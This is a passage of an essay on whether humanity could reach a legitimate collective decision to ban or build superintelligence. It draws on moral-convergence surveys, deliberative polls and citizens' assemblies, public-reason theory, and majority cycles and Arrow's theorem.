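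The gap between two societies' values can widen even when both are moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the difference between them grew by half. Hong Kong may be moving more slowly towards the same view, or it may stop well short of it.

These respondents had not spent years considering the arguments before they were interviewed. Wealth, religion and politics may explain much of the change in their answers. The survey is evidence against the idea that trade and rising wealth are already bringing everyone to the same values, but it provides very little evidence about what people would value with full information and ample time.

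Professional philosophers come somewhat closer to the ideal. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, all of whom worked in English-speaking countries or published in English, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer. They divided fairly evenly among the three main families of moral theory, with 37% favouring virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. More favoured moral realism (62%) than anti-realism (26%). MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about avoidance depends on whether moral judgements motivate by themselves, and 41% thought they do while 39% thought they don't.

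Philosophers agreed more about the standard trolley problem than about theory. 63% would divert the trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 13% would not. Fewer agreed about pushing a man off a footbridge when that was the only way to save the five, which 56% would not do and 22% would. Some everyday questions divided them as much as theory did. For example, 48% thought eating meat was acceptable and 45% thought it was wrong, and specialists in normative ethics were barely more united.

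If a few decades of training and access to the same arguments were enough for convergence, philosophers should agree more than the survey shows. But the survey is limited evidence, because more than three-quarters of those invited did not complete it, its questions came mainly from one intellectual tradition, and it left out moral questions that are no longer in dispute, such as whether slavery is permissible. Thinkers far better than any human might also converge where philosophers haven't. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Bostrom compares even the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. But a ban on superintelligence would leave the reflection largely to humans, so evidence about human convergence matters more here than in MacAskill's original picture.

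Other research looks for fundamental moral disagreement, the kind that remains when people agree on the facts. The philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s and found that many saw little wrong in children's rough play with captured birds, which often killed the birds. He looked for a factual belief that would explain this view, such as the belief that birds feel no pain, but found none.

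In a later experiment, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett sent American employers letters from an invented job applicant who had killed a man in a fight over his honour. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North, but not when the applicant's crime was car theft. Both studies suggest that some disagreements do not come from factual mistakes, though neither shows that the disagreement would survive centuries of argument. Brandt may also have missed a relevant belief.

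### Two careful reflectors

Suppose Ruth and David start with the same two convictions. They think the extinction of humanity would be a catastrophe, largely because so many future people would never live. They also think that nobody loses anything by never being born, so the absence of a happy life is not a loss. These convictions conflict, and under Rawls's method each of them should give up the one they trust less.

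Suppose Ruth and David start with the same two convictions, which seem to conflict: a generation that used up the planet and left nobody after it would have destroyed something enormous, and a couple who decide against having a happy child have done nothing bad. Ruth first meets the argument for the second conviction, keeps it, and comes to count only people who already exist. David first meets the argument for the first and keeps that one. Each then adjusts many other judgements to fit. A thousand years later both are consistent, know every argument and can explain exactly where they diverged. The order in which they met the arguments might matter less and less over time, as a believer in convergence would expect, but by then each has given up many of the judgements that made the other's argument persuasive.

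Suppose research has reduced the risk that a launch kills everyone to 1% and can't reduce it further. Given the previous section's figures, Ruth wants to build, while David, who expects humanity to last a million years without superintelligence, wants to keep the ban. They agree on every fact, and neither has made an error of reasoning. They would agree to build only if the risk fell below David's limit of about 0.14%.

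Even people who agreed that a superintelligence would be safe might disagree about whether to build it. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, which holds that a future run by AI successors might lack what people now care about, even if nothing in it were morally offensive. It contrasts this with the "worthy successor" idea, associated with Dan Faggella, which holds that a great future would have to be radically different from humanity today. People on both sides want to prevent an AI catastrophe. But if David held the first view and Ruth the second, David might refuse to build a perfectly safe superintelligence because he expected it to take over running the world, while Ruth would see that as a reason to build it. They might still settle on a system that left humans in charge, though that would be a compromise for Ruth.

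How much David's refusal matters depends on the lifting threshold, the level of agreement needed to end the ban. If one person in a hundred ended up like David and everyone else like Ruth, a two-thirds vote would lift the ban, but a unanimity rule would keep it in force as long as people like David remained.

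## What organised public deliberation has done to disagreement

Researchers and governments have often brought together people who disagree, given them information and time, and recorded what happened to their views. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports over 1,000 such events worldwide. Most last days or months, while a long reflection might last centuries, so they are weak evidence about where people's values would end up. They are better evidence about whether people who still disagree can reach a decision.

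### How the two main methods work

To form a citizens' assembly, organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen people, and from those who accept they draw a group that resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. The members meet over several weekends. They hear from experts and campaigners, question them, and talk in small groups with a trained moderator. At the end they vote on recommendations they helped write.

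A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s, measures opinion instead of producing proposals. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers poll a random sample, give them vetted and balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and afterwards they answer the same questionnaire again. In the better studies, a control group that didn't attend also answers twice, which shows how far opinion would have moved anyway.

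The size of a panel matters if its vote is to carry weight. Suppose lifting a ban takes a two-thirds vote, and 60% of the population would favour lifting it after deliberating. A random panel of 100 would reach two-thirds by chance about 9% of the time, and a panel of 500 about 0.1% of the time. A larger panel doesn't correct the bias that arises if people who accept the invitation think differently from those who decline it.

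### America in One Room

In the best-known deliberative poll, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Texas in September 2019 discussing immigration, health care, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. A control group of 844 stayed at home (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*).

Participants rated 49 policy proposals before and after deliberating. Democrats and Republicans began extremely far apart on 26. Stanford News (2021) reports that the parties moved closer on 22 of those 26, and by a statistically significant amount on 19. Some changes were very large. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the US roughly halved. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* also found that participants' dislike of the other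 party fell considerably.

This is good evidence that a weekend of deliberation can narrow political disagreement, at least on policy. *DeliberationBench* limits the finding to complex policy questions, rather than issues that mainly express people's identity. Superintelligence could become either kind of issue. It now has supporters and opponents in both American parties, but that might change after a few election campaigns.

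The narrowing may not last, either. Organisers questioned the participants again about a year later, and *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) traces differences in how they voted to greater political engagement. Their changes of opinion seem to have been less durable. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site run by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, says participants moderated their attitudes "in the short run" and asks students why people "ultimately went back to their old views". Agreement that fades by the following year can still be useful to a panel that votes as soon as it finishes deliberating, but the strong public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence asks for would presumably have to last longer.

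### Groups that grew more extreme

Discussion can also drive people apart. In group polarization, people who already lean one way lean further that way after talking to one another. Psychologists first studied this in decisions about risk. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, asked people to advise fictional characters facing a gamble, such as leaving a secure job for a new company that might fail. They stated the lowest odds of success at which they would recommend it. Groups generally accepted lower odds of success than their members had chosen on average. Later experiments found dilemmas on which people leaned towards caution, and discussing these made them more cautious.

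In 2005, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested how group discussion changes political opinions. They recruited about 60 people, liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives from Colorado Springs, and put them in groups of about six from the same city. Each group discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on each issue. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after. Opinions within each group became more alike, but the two cities moved further apart, because the Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative.

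There are two common explanations for why like-minded groups become more extreme, and both are probably partly right. Members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. They also want the others to think well of them, so they shift towards what the group seems to admire. Deliberative polls weaken both effects by mixing the groups, supplying arguments for each side, and collecting opinions in a private questionnaire. This could explain why the Texas and Colorado results differ so much, although the events also differed in length and subject.

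A worldwide reflection might resemble Colorado more than Texas. Most people would discuss superintelligence with their compatriots, in their own language, using their own country's media. If Americans leaned towards building and Europeans towards waiting, years of sincere discussion could harden both positions. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes separate deliberations in many countries, whose results would then go to a single global assembly. The national groups might already have moved apart by the time that assembly met.

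### Agreeing on what the choice is about

People can make a decision easier without moving closer to the same answer. The four options can be ordered from building now, through a fixed delay and a conditional ban, to a permanent ban. A person's ranking is "single-peaked" along this order if she has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. For example, she might favour a fixed delay and rank a permanent ban last. A ranking is not single-peaked if someone wants to build now but prefers a permanent ban to any delay, perhaps because he thinks uncertainty is the worst outcome for investors.

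If everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same row of options, majority cycles can't arise, as a later section explains. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested whether deliberation brings people closer to this condition in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. Using rankings from deliberative polls, they compared how closely participants' preferences fitted a single row before and after deliberation.

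List and colleagues found that the fit improved after deliberation, with larger gains on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People coming to want the same thing did not fully explain the improvement. This bears on the sceptic's second premise, because it means that discussion could make a majority vote workable even while people still disagreed. But the smaller gains on prominent issues suggest that deliberation would help more if it happened before superintelligence became a common topic of political argument.

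Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, doubt that the condition is as modest as it looks. To rank options along one row, people have to agree on what the row measures, and that agreement may be demanding and hard to reconcile with a real variety of outlooks. Someone who cares only about extinction will order policies by extinction risk. Someone who cares most about who controls the technology might prefer an immediate launch by an international body to a launch by one company after a ten-year delay. No single row captures both concerns, and it isn't obvious that people should give one up so that the vote produces a consistent result.

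### From a panel's vote to a decision

Ireland's citizens' assembly is the usual example of an assembly that helped to settle a moral conflict. Since 1983 the country's constitution had included the Eighth Amendment, which in effect banned abortion. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge. After five weekends on the subject, 87% voted against keeping the amendment as it was, and 64% backed access to abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee considered the report, and in May 2018 voters removed the amendment by 66.4% to 33.6%.

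The assembly didn't cause all of this, since opinion had been changing for decades. It also didn't end the disagreement, since a third of voters still wanted the ban. But the country was able to decide, even though the ban had no end date and many people opposed lifting it on deep moral grounds. Lifting it required a simple majority. Voters had approved the amendment in 1983 with 66.9% of the vote, so if both referendums had required two-thirds, the ban would have been adopted and then kept, each time by less than a third of a percentage point.

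In 2017 South Korea asked a citizens' panel whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The government had halted construction and promised to respect the panel's judgement. In the first survey, 36.6% wanted to resume construction, 27.6% wanted to stop it, and 35.8% were undecided. In the final survey, which 471 people took after a month of study and a three-day session, 57.2% wanted to resume, 39.4% wanted to stop, and 3.3% were undecided.

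Deliberation mostly led undecided people to take a side, so both camps grew while the balance between them barely changed. Among people who had taken a side, support for resuming construction was 57% at the beginning and 59% at the end. The panel reached a clear decision with four people in ten against it, and construction resumed. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used the same surveys to test whether AI agents could stand in for the panel. The agents, which the researchers modelled on the records of real respondents, reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Anyone hoping to shorten a long reflection by simulating it would need much better results.

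Members of a citizens' panel can largely agree and still see their proposals rejected or weakened if nobody is bound to act on them, as happened in France. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 citizens worked out how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 straight away, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. Ministers and parliament weakened many others in the climate law of 2021. Macron also dropped a planned referendum on putting the climate into the constitution after the two chambers of parliament failed to agree on a text. When the members met again, they graded the government's response at an average of 3.3 out of 10.

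### Panels that crossed borders

The 2021 Global Assembly on climate tried to represent the whole world with 100 people. Its organisers drew locations by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups recruited people near each one. With 100 seats, a country of eight million people has about a one in ten chance of having a member. The members met online for 11 weeks and wrote a declaration for the UN climate summit in Glasgow, where governments had no duty to respond to it. A successor on climate and food had 105 members, and *Climate and food from a global perspective* gives its programme as 14 three-hour online sessions between January and March 2026.

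Companies and governments have run larger deliberations. Landemore describes a forum that Meta held in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two more, in 2023 and 2024, on chatbots and other generative AI, each with over 1,000 participants. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe included four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, according to Fortune (2023). These events show that organisers can overcome barriers of language and distance. But Meta chose the subject of its forums and kept the decision for itself, and EU citizens already share a parliament and courts.

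Genome editing is the closest parallel in subject matter. In 2020 the political scientist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global citizens' assembly on it in the journal *Science*. The pandemic delayed the assembly, and national panels went ahead first. In Britain, where the law forbids anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a citizens' jury met in 2022 to consider whether to change the law. After hearing the ethical objections, a large majority wanted the government to consider allowing such pregnancies for serious genetic conditions. But all the jurors had personal or family experience of genetic conditions, so they had more to gain than most people.

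### Deliberations about AI

No one seems to have asked a random sample of people to deliberate about superintelligence yet. The panels on AI have dealt with more immediate questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the US and 52 from Colorado, on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions about people. A Swiss assembly met for four days the following month and, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, asked what role people in French-speaking Switzerland wanted AI to play in society. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for global deliberation, was still designing its community assemblies in September 2026, according to its website.

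The closest thing to a test of public deliberation on superintelligence was a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Asked afterwards how likely unimpeded AI development was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, they gave a median answer of 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Among those with little prior familiarity with the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

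This tells us little about what a cross-section of the public would conclude. The audience chose to come, and the event centred on one side's book, which Soares co-wrote. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that a first briefing strongly affects people who know little. In an earlier deliberative poll, participants discussed government use of AI in resettling refugees, helping welfare claimants into work and granting parole. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, reports that they became more supportive as they learned more. The two subjects are very different, so the results don't conflict. But whoever wrote the briefing for a panel on superintelligence would have a lot of influence, and experts, whose estimates of the risk range from negligible to near certain, would struggle to agree on a balanced one.

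Participants in an industry forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, were wary of medical and financial uses but became open to them with safeguards such as approval before a final action, according to Stanford FSI, an institute for international studies. A panel on superintelligence might well respond similarly and choose a conditional ban. It would then have to say what evidence would satisfy it, or leave that hardest part of the decision to someone else.

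### The closing date and the way back

All these groups had an outside authority that chose the question and decided when to stop. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that deliberative polls depend on a limited set of options fixed in advance. Democracy Journal reports that the organisers of a later American poll on electoral reform had a group of liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals. Someone would also have to compile the options for a reflection on superintelligence, and the polls in an earlier section showed that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered.

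The closing date may matter even more. The Korean panel gave an answer because the government wanted one that October. If its members had been told to continue until they agreed, they might still not have finished. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global citizens' assembly on how fast AI should advance, which could supply both a question and a date if enough governments accepted it. A reflection that ends only when people agree has no closing date, and people who prefer the ban lose nothing by prolonging it.

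Most of the decisions were also reversible. Ireland can hold another referendum, France can rewrite its climate law, and South Korea can close a reactor early. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether Harvard should be allowed to do research with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how the board, whose members included a nurse, a nun and an engineer, chose safeguards over a ban after months of hearings. If the safeguards had proved too weak, the city could have tightened them or closed the laboratory. If a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be nobody able to do either. A ban extended for five years can be lifted afterwards, but that would not help the people who die in the meantime. So a panel could reasonably demand more agreement before lifting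 the ban than before extending it. No experiment has shown how ordinary people would weigh an irreversible choice on this scale.

The experiments also don't show how the losing side would react. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 181 online participants considered proposals such as a $30 minimum wage, then saw decisions that went against their own votes. Those who had explored other participants' recorded experiences thought the decisions more legitimate than those who hadn't. But the decisions weren't going to change anyone's wages. A person who expects a launch to kill her children might listen to the other side's experiences with sympathy and still do everything she could to stop the launch.

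## Agreement on a decision without agreement on reasons

The Irish and South Korean panels helped their countries decide, but each decision left a losing side. Sometimes people with conflicting values all want the same decision for different reasons. If that could happen with superintelligence, the sceptic's second premise would be false, because everybody would have reason to accept the same choice without their values converging.

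### Overlapping consensus and agreements without a theory

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls assumed that people who think freely will always disagree about religion, philosophy and how to live. He hoped they could still reach an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives.

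Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should enforce the true religion. Where they tolerated each other, they often did so because neither side could win, and either had reason to resume persecution if it grew strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep supporting the principle they agreed on even if their own group gained power. Their values need not converge, since a Catholic and an atheist can support the same principle and still disagree about God.

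Rawls was thinking of constitutional principles. In 1995 Cass Sunstein described a more everyday version, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle a particular question without agreeing on a theory behind the answer. For example, people might agree to protect an endangered species even though some feel a duty to it, some think it keeps an ecosystem stable, and others think it might yield a medicine. People can also agree on an abstract principle and disagree about cases. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but they disagree about whether abortion is murder.

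People can agree to ban superintelligence for now without agreeing on why. They can also agree on a broad condition for lifting the ban, such as that the technology be safe, while interpreting that condition differently. This is enough to start a ban, but they will have to argue about what "safe" means once somebody claims to have met the condition.

### The coalition for a ban

Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence may have very different reasons for supporting it. An evangelical leader may believe that God gave humans responsibility for the world and that they must not hand it to a machine. A military officer may be concerned mainly with national defence. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues on these grounds in Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building something that could overpower any government's security forces.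 A trade unionist may fear that workers will have nothing left to bargain with, and an AI researcher may expect to lose control of the system. All four people could sign the Statement because its note on context mentions economic obsolescence, lost dignity, national security and extinction.

We can't tell from a signature which of these concerns moved the signer. Still, the coalition looks more like an overlapping consensus than a truce, since Steve Bannon and Susan Rice presumably don't support a prohibition out of fear of each other's strength. A treaty between the US and China might well be a truce, in which each country held back because the other did and might start building again if it thought it could win.

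The four supported the same ban, but each would lift it under different conditions, so a change in circumstances would strain their coalition. If researchers proved that a particular design was controllable, the AI researcher would drop her objection, and the officer might drop his if his own country held the controls. The trade unionist would still object, because a safe superintelligence could do everyone's job. A guaranteed income might satisfy him but not the evangelical.

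### Whether stopping is easier to agree on than building

Given these different conditions, a sceptic could argue that people with different outlooks can agree to stop if each has just one objection, but can agree to build only if every objection from every outlook is answered.

The argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on how likely objections are to be answered. Suppose there are four outlooks with three objections each, and each objection has a 50% chance of receiving a satisfactory answer, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve are answered, so that everyone agrees to build, is 1 in 4,096. The chance that every outlook still has at least one objection, so that everyone agrees to stop, is 59%. If the chance of a satisfactory answer is 80% instead, those figures become 6.9% and 5.7%, and people are divided about 87% of the time. In practice the objections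 are not independent. For example, proof that people could always switch a system off would reassure both the researcher and the officer. This overlap makes universal agreement more likely, whether to build or to stop.

The argument also holds only if one unanswered objection is enough to turn somebody against building superintelligence. This is so for someone who thinks creating a superior mind is sacrilege, whatever the benefits. But most objections are less absolute. The trade unionist might accept losing his job if superintelligence would cure his daughter's illness.

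A ban would also face objections. Miotti proposes enforcing one by monitoring data centres and using export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. A libertarian might object to the monitoring, a poor country to the sanctions, and a dying patient to the delay. Universal agreement to stop would have to satisfy all of them too. The Statement's coalition is broad, but it consists of people who chose to sign, so it does not show that everyone would agree.

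Opponents of building superintelligence have one advantage over developers, which is that they can work together without agreeing on an alternative. Developers have to say what they will build, who will control it and who will benefit, and each answer gives somebody a new reason to object. How much this helps keep a ban in place depends on how many objectors it takes to stop it from being lifted.

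### Public reason and its two forms

Even a broad coalition leaves some people out, and a ban would bind them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, philosophers of public reason hold that such a rule is permissible only if it can be justified to everyone it claims authority over, by arguments they accept or would accept if they reasoned well. This standard doesn't require anyone's actual consent.

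Philosophers disagree about whether people must justify a law with reasons they share. On the shared-reasons view, which Rawls held, people must defend a law with considerations that everyone recognises, such as safety or equal opportunity, although they may weigh them differently. On the different-reasons view, each person needs only a sufficient reason of her own. Gerald Gaus developed this view, and *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (Vallier 2010) defends it. Its supporters call it "convergence", though people's values don't have to converge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* compares it to trading apples for bananas. Both traders have reason to make the exchange, even if one wants the bananas for a religious ritual that the other finds unintelligible.

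The different-reasons view lets the evangelical rely on her religious objection to superintelligence. On the shared-reasons view, she would also have to show that concerns such as jobs or safety supported a ban. But shared reasons may not be enough to decide whether to ban it. Rawls wanted citizens to rely on scientific conclusions only where these were uncontroversial. Experts disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be, so neither side could use its own estimate of the danger, even though that is the most important fact in the decision.

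### Who has to justify themselves

Gaus starts from a presumption in favour of liberty, so people who interfere with others must justify the interference. He holds that a coercive law is legitimate only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, Gaus (2010) has each person compare such a law with "a condition of liberty" and count the coercion itself against the law. A ban on superintelligence would be coercive, since it would be enforced with fines or prison. On this view, the ban would be illegitimate if it did more harm than good for even one reasonable person, which favours the developers.

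But developers also impose something on other people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition. If the default is that nobody exposes anyone else to this danger, developers have to justify themselves, and one reasonable objector can stop them. Rost also argues that citizens might be unable to follow the reasoning of a superintelligence that governed them, so nobody could properly justify its decisions to them. Developers who expect their system to govern would have to defend that as well.

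Ruth and David, the two careful reflectors from an earlier section, disagree about a ban because Ruth counts only people who already exist, while David counts all future generations. Suppose licensing a single supervised project carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, and a free-for-all among companies carries a 20% risk. On Bostrom's figures, Ruth expects another 1,386 years of life under the licence, 1,120 under the free-for-all and 40 under a ban. David prefers the ban, but like Ruth, he prefers the licence to the free-for-all.

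If the starting point is that anyone may build, a rule is acceptable when Ruth and David both prefer it to the free-for-all. Both prefer the licence, but Ruth objects to the ban, so only the licence is acceptable. If the starting point is that nobody may build, the licence is acceptable only when both prefer it to the ban. David objects, so the ban stays. Neither person's wants or beliefs change between the two cases, so whether building goes ahead depends on the starting point.

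Lister (2010) explains in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* that it doesn't matter under majority rule which option counts as doing nothing, but it does under a unanimity rule, because that option wins whenever people disagree. Reasonable people often dispute which option it is. Lister's example is a law against domestic violence, under which the state interferes more with the batterer but no longer treats a person who defends the victim as guilty of assault. Similarly, the state uses force whether it bans superintelligence or permits it, because if building it is legal, the police will arrest anyone who cuts a data centre's power to prevent a launch.

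A careful definition of coercion doesn't settle the dispute either. *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification* (Boettcher, 2016) defines it as a powerful agent's use of enforceable constraints to determine what somebody else does. A launch might kill people without controlling their choices, so by this definition only the ban is clearly coercive. But Boettcher also argues that what needs public justification is political decision-making about a society's basic institutions. If so, permitting a technology that could replace those institutions would seem to need justification as much as forbidding it.

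### Ways to reach a decision anyway

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Public Reason and Political Community* describes Lister's later proposal for what to do when justification fails. People throw out the reasons that others can't share, rather than the law, and decide on the balance of the reasons that remain. Lister calls this a default of exclusion, as opposed to a default of inaction. Under this rule, citizens would set aside the belief that superintelligence is sacrilege and the belief that a universe of pure bliss is the highest good, and weigh deaths from disease against the danger of extinction.

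This could produce a decision for or against building superintelligence. It also allows the majority to coerce people who accept the same reasons but think those reasons support the opposite decision. Lister defends public reason as a kind of friendship between citizens, and the reviewer doubts that friends would treat one another like this.

Gaus offers another solution in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, where he argues that people who will never agree on the best rule may still agree that several rules are better than none, and then choose among these democratically. If Ruth thought a free-for-all had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone, she would prefer even a ban to a free-for-all, and she and David would both find the ban and the licence acceptable. They could then vote, and whoever lost would still have reason to accept the result. Fear of an uncontrolled race could therefore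 make a decision possible, although anyone who found the race tolerable could still object to the ban.

Sometimes no option will be acceptable to everyone, but one will happen anyway. Lister points out that the philosopher Thomas Nagel thought people might have to choose between an illegitimate government and no government. With superintelligence, they might have to choose between an illegitimate ban and an illegitimate launch. They could not use public reason to decide which was worse, so they would need some other standard, such as the ethics of imposing risks on people who object.

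### Who counts as reasonable

All these theories discount some objections. Otherwise a developer who didn't care whether anyone else survived could veto a ban. Chad Van Schoelandt's *Justification, Coercion, and the Place of Public Reason* (2015) discusses the similar problem that public reason seems unable to justify restraining deeply illiberal people who threaten others' basic rights. Rawls considered only reasonable people, meaning those who offer others fair terms, keep to them if others do, and accept that careful thinkers will disagree. Gaus set a lower standard and considered what people would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning.

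Suppose three people would accept extinction risks of at most 0.1%, 5% and 50%. The person in the middle may regard both of the others as reasonable, while the most cautious thinks the boldest is reckless and the boldest thinks the most cautious is paranoid. Lister uses a similar arrangement of views to show how hard it is to define "reasonable" in a way that all reasonable people would accept. Excluding the most cautious people as unreasonable makes a licence easier to justify, while excluding the boldest makes a ban easier to justify. The philosopher Joseph Raz also objected that political decisions affect unreasonable people's lives as much as anyone's. This objection applies to superintelligence, because a failed launch would kill unreasonable people too.

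### From one society to the world

Rawls designed public reason for a constitutional democracy, whose citizens already share ideas such as free and equal citizenship. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he extended his theory to international relations, where the parties to the agreement are peoples rather than individuals. Some are liberal, and others are what he called "decent": they may lack full democracy, but they are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members. Both kinds accept principles such as respecting each other's independence, keeping treaties and not intervening in each other's affairs. "Outlaw states" are not parties to the agreement.

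A treaty among peoples might leave out dissenters at home, since a government could sign on behalf of an evenly divided population. It would also have to include any state capable of building superintelligence, whether or not Rawls would have called it decent. Gaus's principle offers little help, because it covers only a state's own citizens. He accepts that coercing foreigners also needs justification, but his principle includes no standard for it.

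The different-reasons view is easier to apply to the world, because it doesn't require a shared political culture. In 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, including the Soviet Union's. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a UNESCO inquiry into its foundations, reported that people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. But the Declaration was not legally binding, and governments have argued ever since about what its rights require. A ban on superintelligence would need much more precise wording, and it could hardly work if a state as powerful as the Soviet Union stayed outside it.

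## Why majority votes among several options can fail to choose

When no option is acceptable to everyone, people can still vote. A majority vote between two options produces a winner unless it ties. With three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though every voter has a consistent ranking. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. It is the best-known reason to doubt that any rule for combining people's preferences could settle what to do about superintelligence.

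### A majority cycle

Suppose the world votes on three of the four options and divides into three blocs.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders (35%) | Build now | Conditional ban | Permanent ban |
| Cautious voters (33%) | Conditional ban | Permanent ban | Build now |
| Prohibitionists (32%) | Permanent ban | Build now | Conditional ban |

Builders and prohibitionists prefer building to a conditional ban, so building wins 67% to 33%. Builders and cautious voters prefer a conditional ban to a permanent one, so the conditional ban wins 68% to 32%. Cautious voters and prohibitionists prefer a permanent ban to building, so the permanent ban wins 65% to 35%. This is a majority cycle, so whichever option the world adopts, about two-thirds of voters would rather have one of the others.

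The prohibitionists rank a conditional ban last, which looks odd because they want superintelligence never built. A prohibitionist might expect a conditional ban to keep the laboratories and their chips in reserve until some government under pressure declared the technology safe. Superintelligence would then arrive suddenly, when the public thought the danger had passed. If companies built it now, she might think, they would at least do so gradually, with weaker systems whose failures people could learn from. Dean Ball reacted a little like this to the Statement on Superintelligence, objecting to its conditions more than to the idea of a permanent ban.

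Suppose an assembly votes between two options, drops the loser, and puts the winner against the third. The option that the chair holds back until last always wins. If the first vote is between building and a conditional ban, building wins and then loses to the permanent ban. If the first vote is between the two bans, the conditional ban wins and then loses to building. If the first vote is between the permanent ban and building, the permanent ban wins and then loses to the conditional ban.

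The assembly reaches a decision each time, but the order in which the chair schedules the votes determines which one. A cycle prevents a decision only under certain rules, such as one that keeps an existing ban in place until an alternative has beaten every other option.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty isn't peculiar to voting on pairs. He looked for a rule that would turn everyone's rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions he wanted it to meet:

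- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Whether building comes above a conditional ban can't depend on where people put the permanent ban.

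Arrow proved that with three or more options, every rule breaks at least one of the five conditions for some possible set of rankings. He did not prove that real voters have those rankings, or that a vote would yield no result. If each person votes for a favourite, building wins with 35%. A runoff between the two leading options also picks building, by 67% to 33%. Both methods get a winner by breaking the last condition.

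The political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. If he was right, nobody could say that the winning option was what humanity wanted, but a verdict would still be possible, because it requires only a recognised procedure. The theorem doesn't establish the sceptic's second premise either, because Arrow's conditions don't cover what the losers have reason to accept. A loser might accept the result because she agreed to the rule before she knew how the vote would go.

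One attempt to escape Arrow's theorem is to keep strict collective preferences consistent but let collective ties be inconsistent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that any such rule, if it meets Arrow's other conditions, gives every member of some group a veto. If that group were all of humanity, one supporter of a ban could keep it in force, which is the sceptic's problem again.

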